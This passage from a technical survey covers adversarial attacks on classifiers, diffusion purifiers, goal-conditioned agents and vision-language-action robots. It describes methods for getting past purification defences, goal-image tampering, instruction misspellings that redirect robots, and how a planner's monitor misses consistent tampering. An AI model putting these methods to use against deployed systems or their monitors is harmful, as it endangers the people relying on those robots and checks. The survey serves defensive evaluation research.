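$$\max_z\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\mathcal L\Big(C\Big(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|}\Big),y\Big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{\|G(z)-x\|}{784}\le 0.0051.$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $y$ is the true label, and $\mathcal L$ measures how strongly the classifier favours a wrong label. The random vector $\tau$ stands in for the projection's error, $\sigma$ sets its size, and 784 is the number of pixels. Averaging over 100 random shifts favours codes whose whole neighbourhood is misclassified, so the classifier still gets the label wrong when the projection is slightly off.

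Jalal and colleagues describe the defence's accuracy as falling from a claimed 96% to 55% and then to 3%. The drop from 55% to 3% is a fair comparison, since both attacks faced the same projection settings and the same nominal limit on changes to the image. The drop from 96% to 55% is a less exact comparison, because the 96% stands for results that ranged from 91.6% to 98.9% under attacks with different limits, and because Athalye and colleagues ran 20,000 descent steps, compared with 200 in the original. The number of steps mattered little, since the attack by Jalal and colleagues reduced accuracy to 5% with the original settings.

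Athalye and colleagues report their result as 55% accuracy in their summary table, 45% attack success in the main text, and 50% in the appendix. The first two figures agree, so the 50% is probably a loose rounding.

The limit on changes was fairly generous. At 0.0051 per pixel, it allowed a total distance of $0.0051\times784\approx4.0$, the distance between two images that differ in 16 pixels, each black in one image and white in the other.

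### A bound from the triangle inequality

Jalal and colleagues also analysed projection in general, for a defence that rejects any image more than $\eta$ from its projection. Suppose that an honest image $x$ passes with projection $G(z)$. An attacker changes it by at most $\varepsilon$ to make $x'$, which passes with projection $G(z')$. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between the two projections is no greater than the distance by way of $x$ and $x'$:

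$$\|G(z)-G(z')\|\le\|G(z)-x\|+\|x-x'\|+\|x'-G(z')\|\le 2\eta+\varepsilon.$$

With $\eta=1$ and $\varepsilon=1.5$, the two images that reach the classifier are at most 3.5 apart. If the classifier gives the same label to any two generator outputs within that distance, the attacker can't change the label of any honest image that passes the rejection test. This holds even when the descent search works badly, because the test measures the distance to whatever image the search returned.

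The bound does not guarantee that projection shrinks the attacker's change. Even with a perfect generator, which would allow $\eta = 0$, the two projections could still be $\varepsilon$ apart. A real generator reproduces unaltered images imperfectly, so $\eta$ must be large enough to accept them, and any increase in $\eta$ raises the bound by twice as much.

To measure the worst case, Jalal and colleagues searched for pairs of codes that satisfy the bound but whose images get different labels. They say this reduces the accuracy of a basic project-and-classify defence to 0%. But both images come from the search, and neither has to resemble a real one. On CelebA faces, the classifier gave different labels to 57% of the valid pairs, yet none of these pairs fooled the complete defence, because the projection moved them. The search can therefore overstate what a real attacker could do.

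### Training on the pairs

If the problem is pairs of similar generator outputs with different labels, the classifier can train on those pairs. Jalal and colleagues started with an MNIST classifier that had already undergone ordinary adversarial training (training on attacked images). They found 50 such pairs, adjusted the classifier once to make its outputs on each pair more alike, and then resumed adversarial training for five passes through the data. They repeated this about ten times. The table gives accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack for two limits on the total change.

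| Training method | Limit of 1.5 (%) | Limit of 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 89.93 | 76.09 |
| TRADES, a rival method | 91.88 | 69.59 |
| Adversarial training with generator pairs | 96.26 | 95.21 |

The improvement from 91.88% to 96.26% is a gain over TRADES. Compared with the classifier they started from, the gain was 6.3 points.

Raising the limit lowered the other two classifiers' scores by 14 and 22 points, but this one's by only 1. The training may have worked well, or the attack may have been stuck. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs of a stuck attack, since a much larger limit should make an attack much more successful. The table also covers only one kind of attack, at limits well below the 4.0 used against Defense-GAN.

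Training reduced the problem on faces, but the search still found different labels for 22% of pairs afterwards. Jalal and colleagues warn that training on too many pairs can make the classifier fit quirks of the generator and guess at random.

### Connected codes and separate clusters

Some errors come from the shape of the generator's range. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) considers data in separate clusters, such as one for each digit. The likely codes of a single Gaussian form a ball, which is connected, and a continuous generator can't map a connected set to separate pieces. If it produces both 3s and 8s, it must also produce a chain of images from one to the other. Since the clusters don't touch, part of the chain lies off the data manifold. The wall in LEAP's navigation task caused a similar problem by leaving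 a hole in the set of valid positions.

The theorem covers codes drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. If the mixture has fewer components than the data have clusters, there is a density threshold for which the region where the generator's density is above the threshold has a different number of separate pieces from the same region for the data. At some point, then, the generator's density is above the threshold and the data's is below it. The proof requires the gaps between clusters to be wide compared with the noise in the data.

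Jang and colleagues tested the consequences on three datasets of points in the plane, arranged as two moons, three spirals or two circles. They moved points 0.2 away from their curve, projected them, and measured how far they ended up from their original positions. With one Gaussian too few, the average errors were 0.65, 1.52 and 0.70, so projection left the points farther away on average than the 0.2 they had been moved. Some searches started on the wrong curve and stayed there, and others ended between the curves. With one Gaussian per cluster, the errors fell to 0.15, 0.44 and 0.18. The better model also started a search in every cluster, so not all of the gain comes from the topology.

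A generator with the right topology wouldn't have been enough to save Defense-GAN. Jang and colleagues assume that the classifier is right everywhere on the true manifold, but real classifiers aren't. The MNIST classifier that Athalye and colleagues attacked was wrong on 0.7% of ordinary test images, and a perfect generator could also produce images like those.

### Diffusion purification and stronger attacks

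Later defences replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. In DiffPure, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls the canonical diffusion-based defence for images, the defender adds random noise to the input and then uses the model to remove it. The noise should mask the attacker's change, and the denoising should bring the image back towards the manifold. However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers usually weaken perturbations by smoothing them and rarely restore the response to the clean image.

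The evaluation of DiffPure followed the same course as Defense-GAN's. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. They had estimated the gradient with a memory-saving approximation, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) objected that the approximation depends on the quality of a numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failure of standard attacks to unstable gradients, high memory use and the randomness of the defence. *ADBM* (2024) still judged the existing tests insufficient. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), two re-evaluations lowered the estimate to about 46%, and a third lowered it to 16.8% by controlling the randomness.

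Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient through the whole purification. Their method saves the image after each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. This takes about twice as long, but memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. Samangouei and colleagues had argued that this calculation becomes prohibitive for long searches, but Du and colleagues carried it out for a defence with 1,500 steps.

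| Defence and test images | Accuracy in earlier reports (%) | Accuracy with exact gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 70.64 | 42.75 |
| Discrete-step diffusion, CIFAR-10 | 54.69 | 35.29 |
| Energy-based purification, CIFAR-10 | 54.90 | 6.08 |
| DiffPure with ResNet-50, ImageNet | 40.93 | 22 |
| DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2, ImageNet | 44.39 | 34 |

The energy-based defence moves an image over 1,500 steps towards images that a learned function rates as likely. Du and colleagues attacked a version retrained with a smoother network. This version still scored 49.8% under BPDA, so retraining doesn't explain the fall to 6.08%. The ImageNet tests used only 100 images, so those figures are less precise.

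Evaluation errors can also favour the attacker. A randomised defence may fail once on an image it usually classifies correctly, and counting that as a successful attack makes the defence look worse than it is. When Du and colleagues rechecked DiffAttack's images, purifying each one 50 times, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% originally reported.

Their 42.75% figure comes from averaging over random noise that the attacker can't predict. This may explain much of the gap from the 16.8% figure, and it suggests that a good part of DiffPure's remaining robustness comes from randomness.

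New purifiers with better results continue to appear. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the BPDA attack, compared with an earlier best of 39.16%. But BPDA can be far too weak. Against DiffPure, Du and colleagues found that BPDA left accuracy at 86%, while exact gradients reduced it to 42%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that BPDA works well on purifiers that leave clean images almost unchanged, but diffusion purifiers alter them considerably.

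Strong tests also take a lot of compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a weaker purifier with nine diffusion steps. The attack ran for two days on two A100 processors and, in the worst case, left nine of 64 correctly classified images correct. An attack that used less compute had failed completely against the same kind of defence.

All the figures so far come from attacks that limit how much each pixel or the image as a whole may change. The DiffBreak attack drops this limit and makes smooth, broad changes that leave the image looking similar to the original. These changes resemble natural variation, so the denoiser tends to leave them in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%. *TARO* also proposes a purifier that kept substantially more accuracy under this attack, though the evidence comes from the same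 paper.

### Replacing the classifier with a policy

None of these experiments involved a goal-conditioned policy, so the conclusions about goals are inferences. Those conclusions depend on whether the adversary tampers with someone else's goal or supplies its own.

Suppose first that an honest user sends the delivery robot a photograph $g$ of the kitchen, and an adversary can change it by at most $\varepsilon$ in transit. The triangle inequality still applies, so the policy receives an image within $2\eta+\varepsilon$ of the one it would have received without tampering. If its actions hardly differ between generator outputs that close together, tampering can't do much harm in any one state. Training on pairs could encourage this, but it could also teach the policy to ignore small details that matter, such as whether a door in the photograph is open.

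An adversary that sets the goal outright has no honest photograph to stay near. The limit $\varepsilon$ disappears, and with it any useful bound. The adversary can choose a code and submit the generator's own output, which a perfect projection returns unchanged and which passes the rejection test for any $\eta$. Its problem is then

$$\max_z J(G(z)),$$

where $J$ measures the harm. If the real projection shifts the image slightly, the adversary can average over small shifts, as Jalal and colleagues did. A classifier makes one decision, whereas a policy acts many times as its view changes, so the adversary would also have to average over the states the robot passes through. That makes the search more expensive and perhaps less reliable.

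The adversary may be able to cause harm without making the policy fail. A clear photograph of the space in front of a fire exit is a valid goal, and a robot that correctly goes there and waits will block the exit. Projection should leave this image largely unchanged because it already lies on the manifold.

A planner such as LEAP already proposes decoder outputs, so projecting them onto the same decoder's range would change nothing. Its search over codes for the best value also has the same form as the search that broke Defense-GAN. LEAP's search had some success, but it used far fewer evaluations and a likelihood penalty, and it wasn't designed to find errors. The classifier results show that a network can be wrong about many images within a generator's range, so restricting the search to that range doesn't make the value function reliable there.

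Random purification might make a single attempt less likely to succeed, but an adversary can often try again. If a goal image causes harm after one purification in five, the adversary needs five attempts on average. A test that averages over 50 purifications would probably count the same image as a failed attack.

Purification could also distort legitimate new goals. Du and colleagues tested purifiers trained on other datasets. With a purifier trained on photographs of food, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.75% for clean images and 7.65% under attack. With one trained on a broad dataset that included CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.43% and 37.89%. A purifier trained only on the building's old rooms might likewise make a photograph of the new meeting room look more like one of the old rooms.

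Some evidence suggests that adaptive attacks also work against agents. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studied agents that view web-shop pages as images. When the attacker didn't know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with image compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker knew the defence, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. These results come from only 60 pages, and the attacker altered what the agent saw, not its goal.

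Using stored photographs avoids one of Defense-GAN's weaknesses. A generator's outputs vary continuously, so engineers can't check how the policy behaves on every possible image. If a robot has 5,000 stored photographs, engineers can test each one as a goal from a range of starting positions and delete those that cause trouble. The adversary can then give the policy only tested images, though it can still exploit errors in the matching.

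## ReRoGCRL: adversarial perturbation of goal-conditioned agents

The attacks on Defense-GAN fooled classifiers, but a smaller and newer group of experiments tests attacks on agents and robot policies. In most of these experiments, the adversary can make only a small change to a legitimate goal or to what the robot sees, such as altering the delivery robot's photograph of the kitchen too slightly for a person to notice.

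### Attacking an agent that rarely earns a reward

Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning look for a small change to the state that lowers the estimated value $Q$ of the agent's action. These attacks need $Q$ to be accurate, and Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *ReRoGCRL* that it often isn't in goal-conditioned tasks. Their agents earn a reward of 1 within a set distance of the goal and 0 elsewhere, so most experience gives little information about which actions are bad. An attack that relies on an inaccurate value network can even help the agent. In one task, a ten-step attack of this kind raised the average return from 14.8 to 19.9. The attacker also needs a copy of the value network, which a deployed robot may not carry because it acts using only the policy.

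Yin and colleagues propose the Semi-Contrastive Representation (SCR) attack, which uses only the policy network. Let $\psi(s,g)$ be the output of that network's first layer. The attack searches for altered inputs $s'$ and $g'$ that maximise

$$\psi(s',g')^\top\,\psi(s^-,g^-)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|s'-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_s,\;\;\|g'-g\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_g,$$

where $(s^-,g^-)$ is a "negative" pair that the agent ought to treat differently from the real one. If the product is large, the first layer responds to the altered inputs much as it would to the negative pair. Contrastive attacks on image models also push an input away from similar examples, but in reinforcement learning it is hard to say which examples are similar, so this attack uses only the negative ones. Yin and colleagues create them by reversing the sign of every number in the state, the goal or both. The result need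 not be a possible state.

The attacker must know the weights of the first layer and alter the inputs at every step, but doesn't need the rewards or a model of the environment. The definition covers changes to the state, the goal or both. The paper's main results change only the state, and its appendix covers changes to the goal alone and to both inputs. (The column headings "state", "goal" and "state+goal" are misleading, because they name the part of the negative pair with reversed signs.)

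### Results on four robot-arm tasks

In the four simulated tasks, a robot arm reaches for a point, or pushes, slides or picks up an object. The goal is a position given by three coordinates, not an image. The attack can change each input number by up to 0.1. The paper doesn't state the units, but if they are metres, the attack can move the target up to 10 cm along each axis. The altered goal is then a nearby position, which a plausibility filter would normally accept.

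Yin and colleagues trained three algorithms on fixed datasets in which all or 90% of the behaviour was random. DDPG maximises a learned value, GCSL imitates relabelled experience, and GoFAR is the weighted imitation method from GOAT's benchmark. The paper reports discounted returns instead of success rates. With 50 steps per episode and a discount factor of 0.98, the highest possible return is about 31.8. A return of 16 could mean that half the attempts succeeded immediately, or that all of them succeeded after about 19 steps.

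The table shows the lowest average return that any version of the SCR attack achieved, over five training runs.

| Algorithm and task | No attack | State altered | Goal altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, picking | 14.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| DDPG, pushing | 12.8 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| DDPG, reaching | 29.9 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 24.7 |
| GoFAR, picking | 21.0 | 15.7 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| GoFAR, pushing | 18.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
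| GoFAR, reaching | 27.8 | 11.2 | 22.6 | 25.9 |

Altering only the goal can seriously hurt an agent's performance, as it did for DDPG in the reaching task. Random changes of the same size to the state left that agent's return at 28.9. GCSL was harder to disrupt there, and altering the state reduced its return by only 5%. The sliding task isn't very informative because DDPG's return was only 0.6 without an attack.

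These figures probably understate the agents' vulnerability. An attacker who can alter both inputs can always leave one alone, so the last column should never be higher than the lower of the two before it. It is higher in four of the six rows, so the search missed attacks that the same paper had already found. There may also be a labelling error, because for one version of the attack, 11 of the 12 results reported for altered states are identical to results reported for altered goals, including their standard deviations. None of the figures in the table above come from that version.

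### Training the agent to react less

Both parts of the defence in *ReRoGCRL* are meant to make the agent less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Neither part examines, replaces or rejects goals, so a goal far from the training data reaches the policy unchanged.

The first part, adversarial augmentation, runs the SCR attack on each batch of training data and then trains the policy and value networks on the original and altered inputs together. Across five kinds of attack on the state, this raised DDPG's lowest return from 1.9 to 27.7 in reaching, from 5.4 to 10.8 in pushing and from 7.8 to 14.5 in picking. It did little for GoFAR, whose lowest return rose from 11.2 to 14.0 in reaching but fell slightly in pushing and picking.

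The second part modifies SimSR, an existing method that trains the first layer to give two situations similar representations if they have similar rewards and lead to similar futures. In goal-conditioned tasks the rewards are usually both 0, so comparing them is uninformative. Yin and colleagues compare sensitivities instead. Writing $x_i$ and $x_j$ for two state-goal pairs, $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ for small changes to their states, and $M$ for the cosine distance between representations, they add the penalty

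$$\left|\frac{M(x_i,\,x_i+\delta_i)}{\|\delta_i\|}-\frac{M(x_j,\,x_j+\delta_j)}{\|\delta_j\|}\right|$$

and a similar term for changes to the goals. Each fraction measures how far the representation moves for a given change in the input. But the penalty depends only on the difference between the fractions, so a network that was equally oversensitive everywhere would incur no penalty. It isn't obvious why this should make an agent robust.

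The measured benefit is also doubtful. SimSR without the penalty already kept DDPG's lowest return in the reaching task at 26.8. The paper's summary lists 29.9 with the penalty, but in its full results a value-based attack reduced the return to 27.5. More worryingly, in seven of eight combinations of algorithm and task, the return and its standard deviation were exactly the same under the SCR attacks as without an attack, although random noise usually did change the results for the same agents. Most likely, the attack's gradient had vanished, so the attack did not change the inputs. The first tests of Defense-GAN had a similar fault.

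Yin and colleagues ran their standard attacks on the defended agents but report no attack designed to get around the defence, such as one aimed at the agent's final actions instead of its first layer. The standard attacks altered only the state, so they don't show whether the defence protects against an altered goal.

### Tampering with a goal image

*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for goal images. It describes an attack on LeWorldModel, the planner that looks for actions whose predicted final code is close to the code of the goal image. The attacker picks a false goal, such as the same scene with an object moved, and computes its code. The attacker then changes each colour value in the original goal image by at most 4/255, so that the encoder gives the image nearly the same code as the false goal. This takes about half a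 second and requires the encoder's weights, but not the planner or the model that predicts the future.

The table shows how often the planner reached the true goal. In the last column, Bhosikar and colleagues gave the planner an undisguised image of the false goal.

| Task | Honest goal (%) | Random noise, 8/255 (%) | Attack, 4/255 (%) | Attack, 8/255 (%) | Undisguised false goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
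| Push-T (push a block into place) | 87.0 | 87.7 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| Two-Room (navigate) | 86.0 | 87.2 | 38.4 | 30.0 | 38.4 |
| Reacher (move an arm) | 61.2 | 60.4 | 29.6 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Cube (move a cube) | 70.0 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.6 |

In Push-T, the disguised goal at 8/255 harmed performance nearly as much as openly replacing the goal. The block ended closer to the false position than to the true one in 65% of those runs, so the attack was steering the robot toward the false goal, not just making it fail. The effect on Cube was smaller because the cube started close enough to its goal to count as a success in 73% of the episodes.

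One control experiment shows that a goal can mislead the planner without any attacker. A redrawn goal image for Reacher showed the arm in exactly the same position, but the software drew the chequered floor slightly out of line with the training images. The encoder placed the redrawn image further from the original than an image in which the arm had moved by 0.4 radians. Success fell from 56% to between 27% and 30%, even though the goal was valid and reachable and only an irrelevant detail of the image was unfamiliar.

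LeWorldModel has a monitor that compares each predicted code with the code of the next camera image. It flagged every clip with one altered camera image, but only about half of those altered consistently throughout. It can't detect an altered goal because the model never predicts the goal image. The statistic behind the model's Gaussian regulariser was also useless as an alarm, since it flagged between 49% and 100% of unaltered recordings in which little moved.

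### What the tampering means for a filter

A filter that works on codes would probably do little against this attack. The tampered image has nearly the same code as a real scene, so a likelihood filter should score it as ordinary. A reachability classifier that takes the code as input would evaluate the false goal, which the robot may well be able to reach. If the robot matched goals to stored photographs by their codes, the attack could also cause a false match.

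Matching by pixels would resist small changes better than matching with a learned encoder. LeWorldModel's images have 150,528 colour values, so if colours run from 0 to 1, changing each value by at most 4/255 moves an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 6.1. By the triangle inequality, its distance to each stored photograph also changes by at most 6.1, so this attacker can't change the match if the right photograph is nearer than all the others by more than 12.2. But harmless changes can be much larger. Brightening every colour value by 0.05 moves the image by 19, so a cloudy day might change the match when the attacker couldn't. A learned encoder can ignore the weather, but the attacker's small changes can alter its matches.

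### Small edits to instructions

Many robots take their goals as written instructions. Vision-language-action models turn an instruction and camera images into movements, and they reread the instruction each time they choose new actions. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) searched for small spelling changes that make the robot carry out a different task. The edited instruction must still read as the original and can't name the attacker's task. For example, a misspelling of "stove" led a robot to put a bowl on a plate.

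The search tries candidate instructions on the robot policy and uses the resulting situations to choose better ones. It succeeded in more than 90% of cases for seven of nine policies, with an average of 3.4 character edits. These rates cover only cases where the robot could do both tasks when asked plainly. The attack also worked on a physical robot arm.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues also tested something close to a projection filter. The filter replaces each instruction with the nearest one on a list of validated tasks, much as the delivery robot could replace a submitted image with a stored photograph. For one policy, attack success fell from 95.1% to 7.4%, while the policy kept 94.2% of its normal success rate. Correcting the spelling of the instructions instead left attack success at 31.8%.

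This is the best published result for a filter of this kind, but the main experiments don't include a search for instructions that exploit the filter, meaning text whose nearest match is the wrong task. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" differ by four letters. If the filter measures nearness by counting the letters that differ, three changes are enough to make it choose the plate. The altered text might no longer pass as the original instruction, which is a real obstacle to the attack if a person reads it first. Wording the validated tasks very differently from one another would also make the attack harder.

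*SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also edits instructions, but without access to the model's internals. Across six models, the edits reduced task success by 20.6%, and the robots took 55% more actions. SABER measures a general loss of performance, whereas Puthumanaillam and colleagues count robots that complete the attacker's task, so the lower figure of 20.6% doesn't show that the models SABER tested are safer.

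### Altered camera images

Other attacks change what the robot sees instead of its goal. *How vulnerable is my policy?* (Patil, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied five kinds of policy that learn from demonstrations. It used universal perturbations, each a single fixed pattern added to every camera image, with a limit of 16/256 per colour value. In a task where a robot lifts a cube, patterns computed separately for each policy reduced success to zero for four of the five policies and to 64% for the fifth. With random noise, success was between 80% and 100%.

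Some patterns also worked on policies they weren't made for. In Push-T, the pattern made for one policy reduced three others to scores between 0.08 and 0.17, compared with 0.55 to 0.61 under random noise. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise, was more resistant and scored 0.71, but a pattern made for that policy reduced its score to 0.14. An attacker can therefore sometimes succeed without access to the robot's weights, though testing a policy with a pattern made for another may make it look safer than it is.

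Patil and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, which averages the policy's actions over 100 noisy copies of the image. Like the defence in *ReRoGCRL*, it changes how the agent responds to an input but doesn't reject any inputs. Against an attack computed separately for each image, it raised the diffusion policy's success rate from 25% to 98% at lifting, but only from 23% to 24% in Push-T. They suggest that averaging fails when there are several good ways to act, as with the two routes round the lift shaft. They don't describe an attack that takes the averaging into account.

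Two other studies place the disturbance in the scene. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, put a printed-style patch in the camera's view. The patch weakens the match between the model's internal codes for the image and the instruction, so it can interfere with the goal without changing its wording. They report that their defence reduces the damage. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a patterned ball in the robot's workspace, which its designers optimise using only the model's outputs. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) covers a wider range of attacks, which change the instruction, the images and the match between them.

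In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (Purves, Liò and Cangea, 2022), the adversary acts after each of the agent's moves and tries to push the environment away from the goal. Training the agent against earlier copies of itself helped it cope. A filter on goals would not help here, because the adversary changes none of the agent's inputs.

### When the adversary chooses the goal

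An adversary who controls the whole goal doesn't need a hidden pattern or misspelling. Two of the studies above measured this case for comparison. The undisguised false goals given to LeWorldModel were ordinary scenes, and they cut success by more than half in three of the four tasks. Before attacking each robot policy, Puthumanaillam and colleagues checked that it would carry out the attacker's task when asked directly. The policy they used to test their filter did so 91.7% of the time. The filter's list of validated tasks wouldn't stop such a request if it included the attacker's task.

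*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies this kind of control in teams of robots. Its attacker inserts instructions that set a new goal, such as breaking two household objects or carrying out a hazardous sequence of four actions. The robot needs some of the broken objects for its real task, so it can't finish that task even if it later returns to it. As with the photograph of the fire exit, the robot can achieve these goals, so a reachability filter would correctly pass them. A familiarity filter would stop them only if they were absent from the training data.

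### The missing test of a goal filter

A search of the literature found no published experiment that tests a density, projection or reachability filter on goals against an adaptive adversary. The list of validated instructions comes closest, but its main results don't include an attack adapted to it. Bhosikar and colleagues tested no new defence, but they suggest comparing the goal's encoding with that of the first camera image, smoothing the input, or training the encoder on attacked images. They add that any such defence should be tested against an attacker who knows about it.

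LeWorldModel would be a convenient place to start testing filters, because its weights are public and the attack's success rate without a filter is already known. Researchers could put each kind of filter in front of the planner and let the attacker search for images that pass the filter and misdirect the robot. They could also run honest but unfamiliar goals to measure how many good requests each filter refuses. They would need to report results separately for tampered goals and freely chosen ones.
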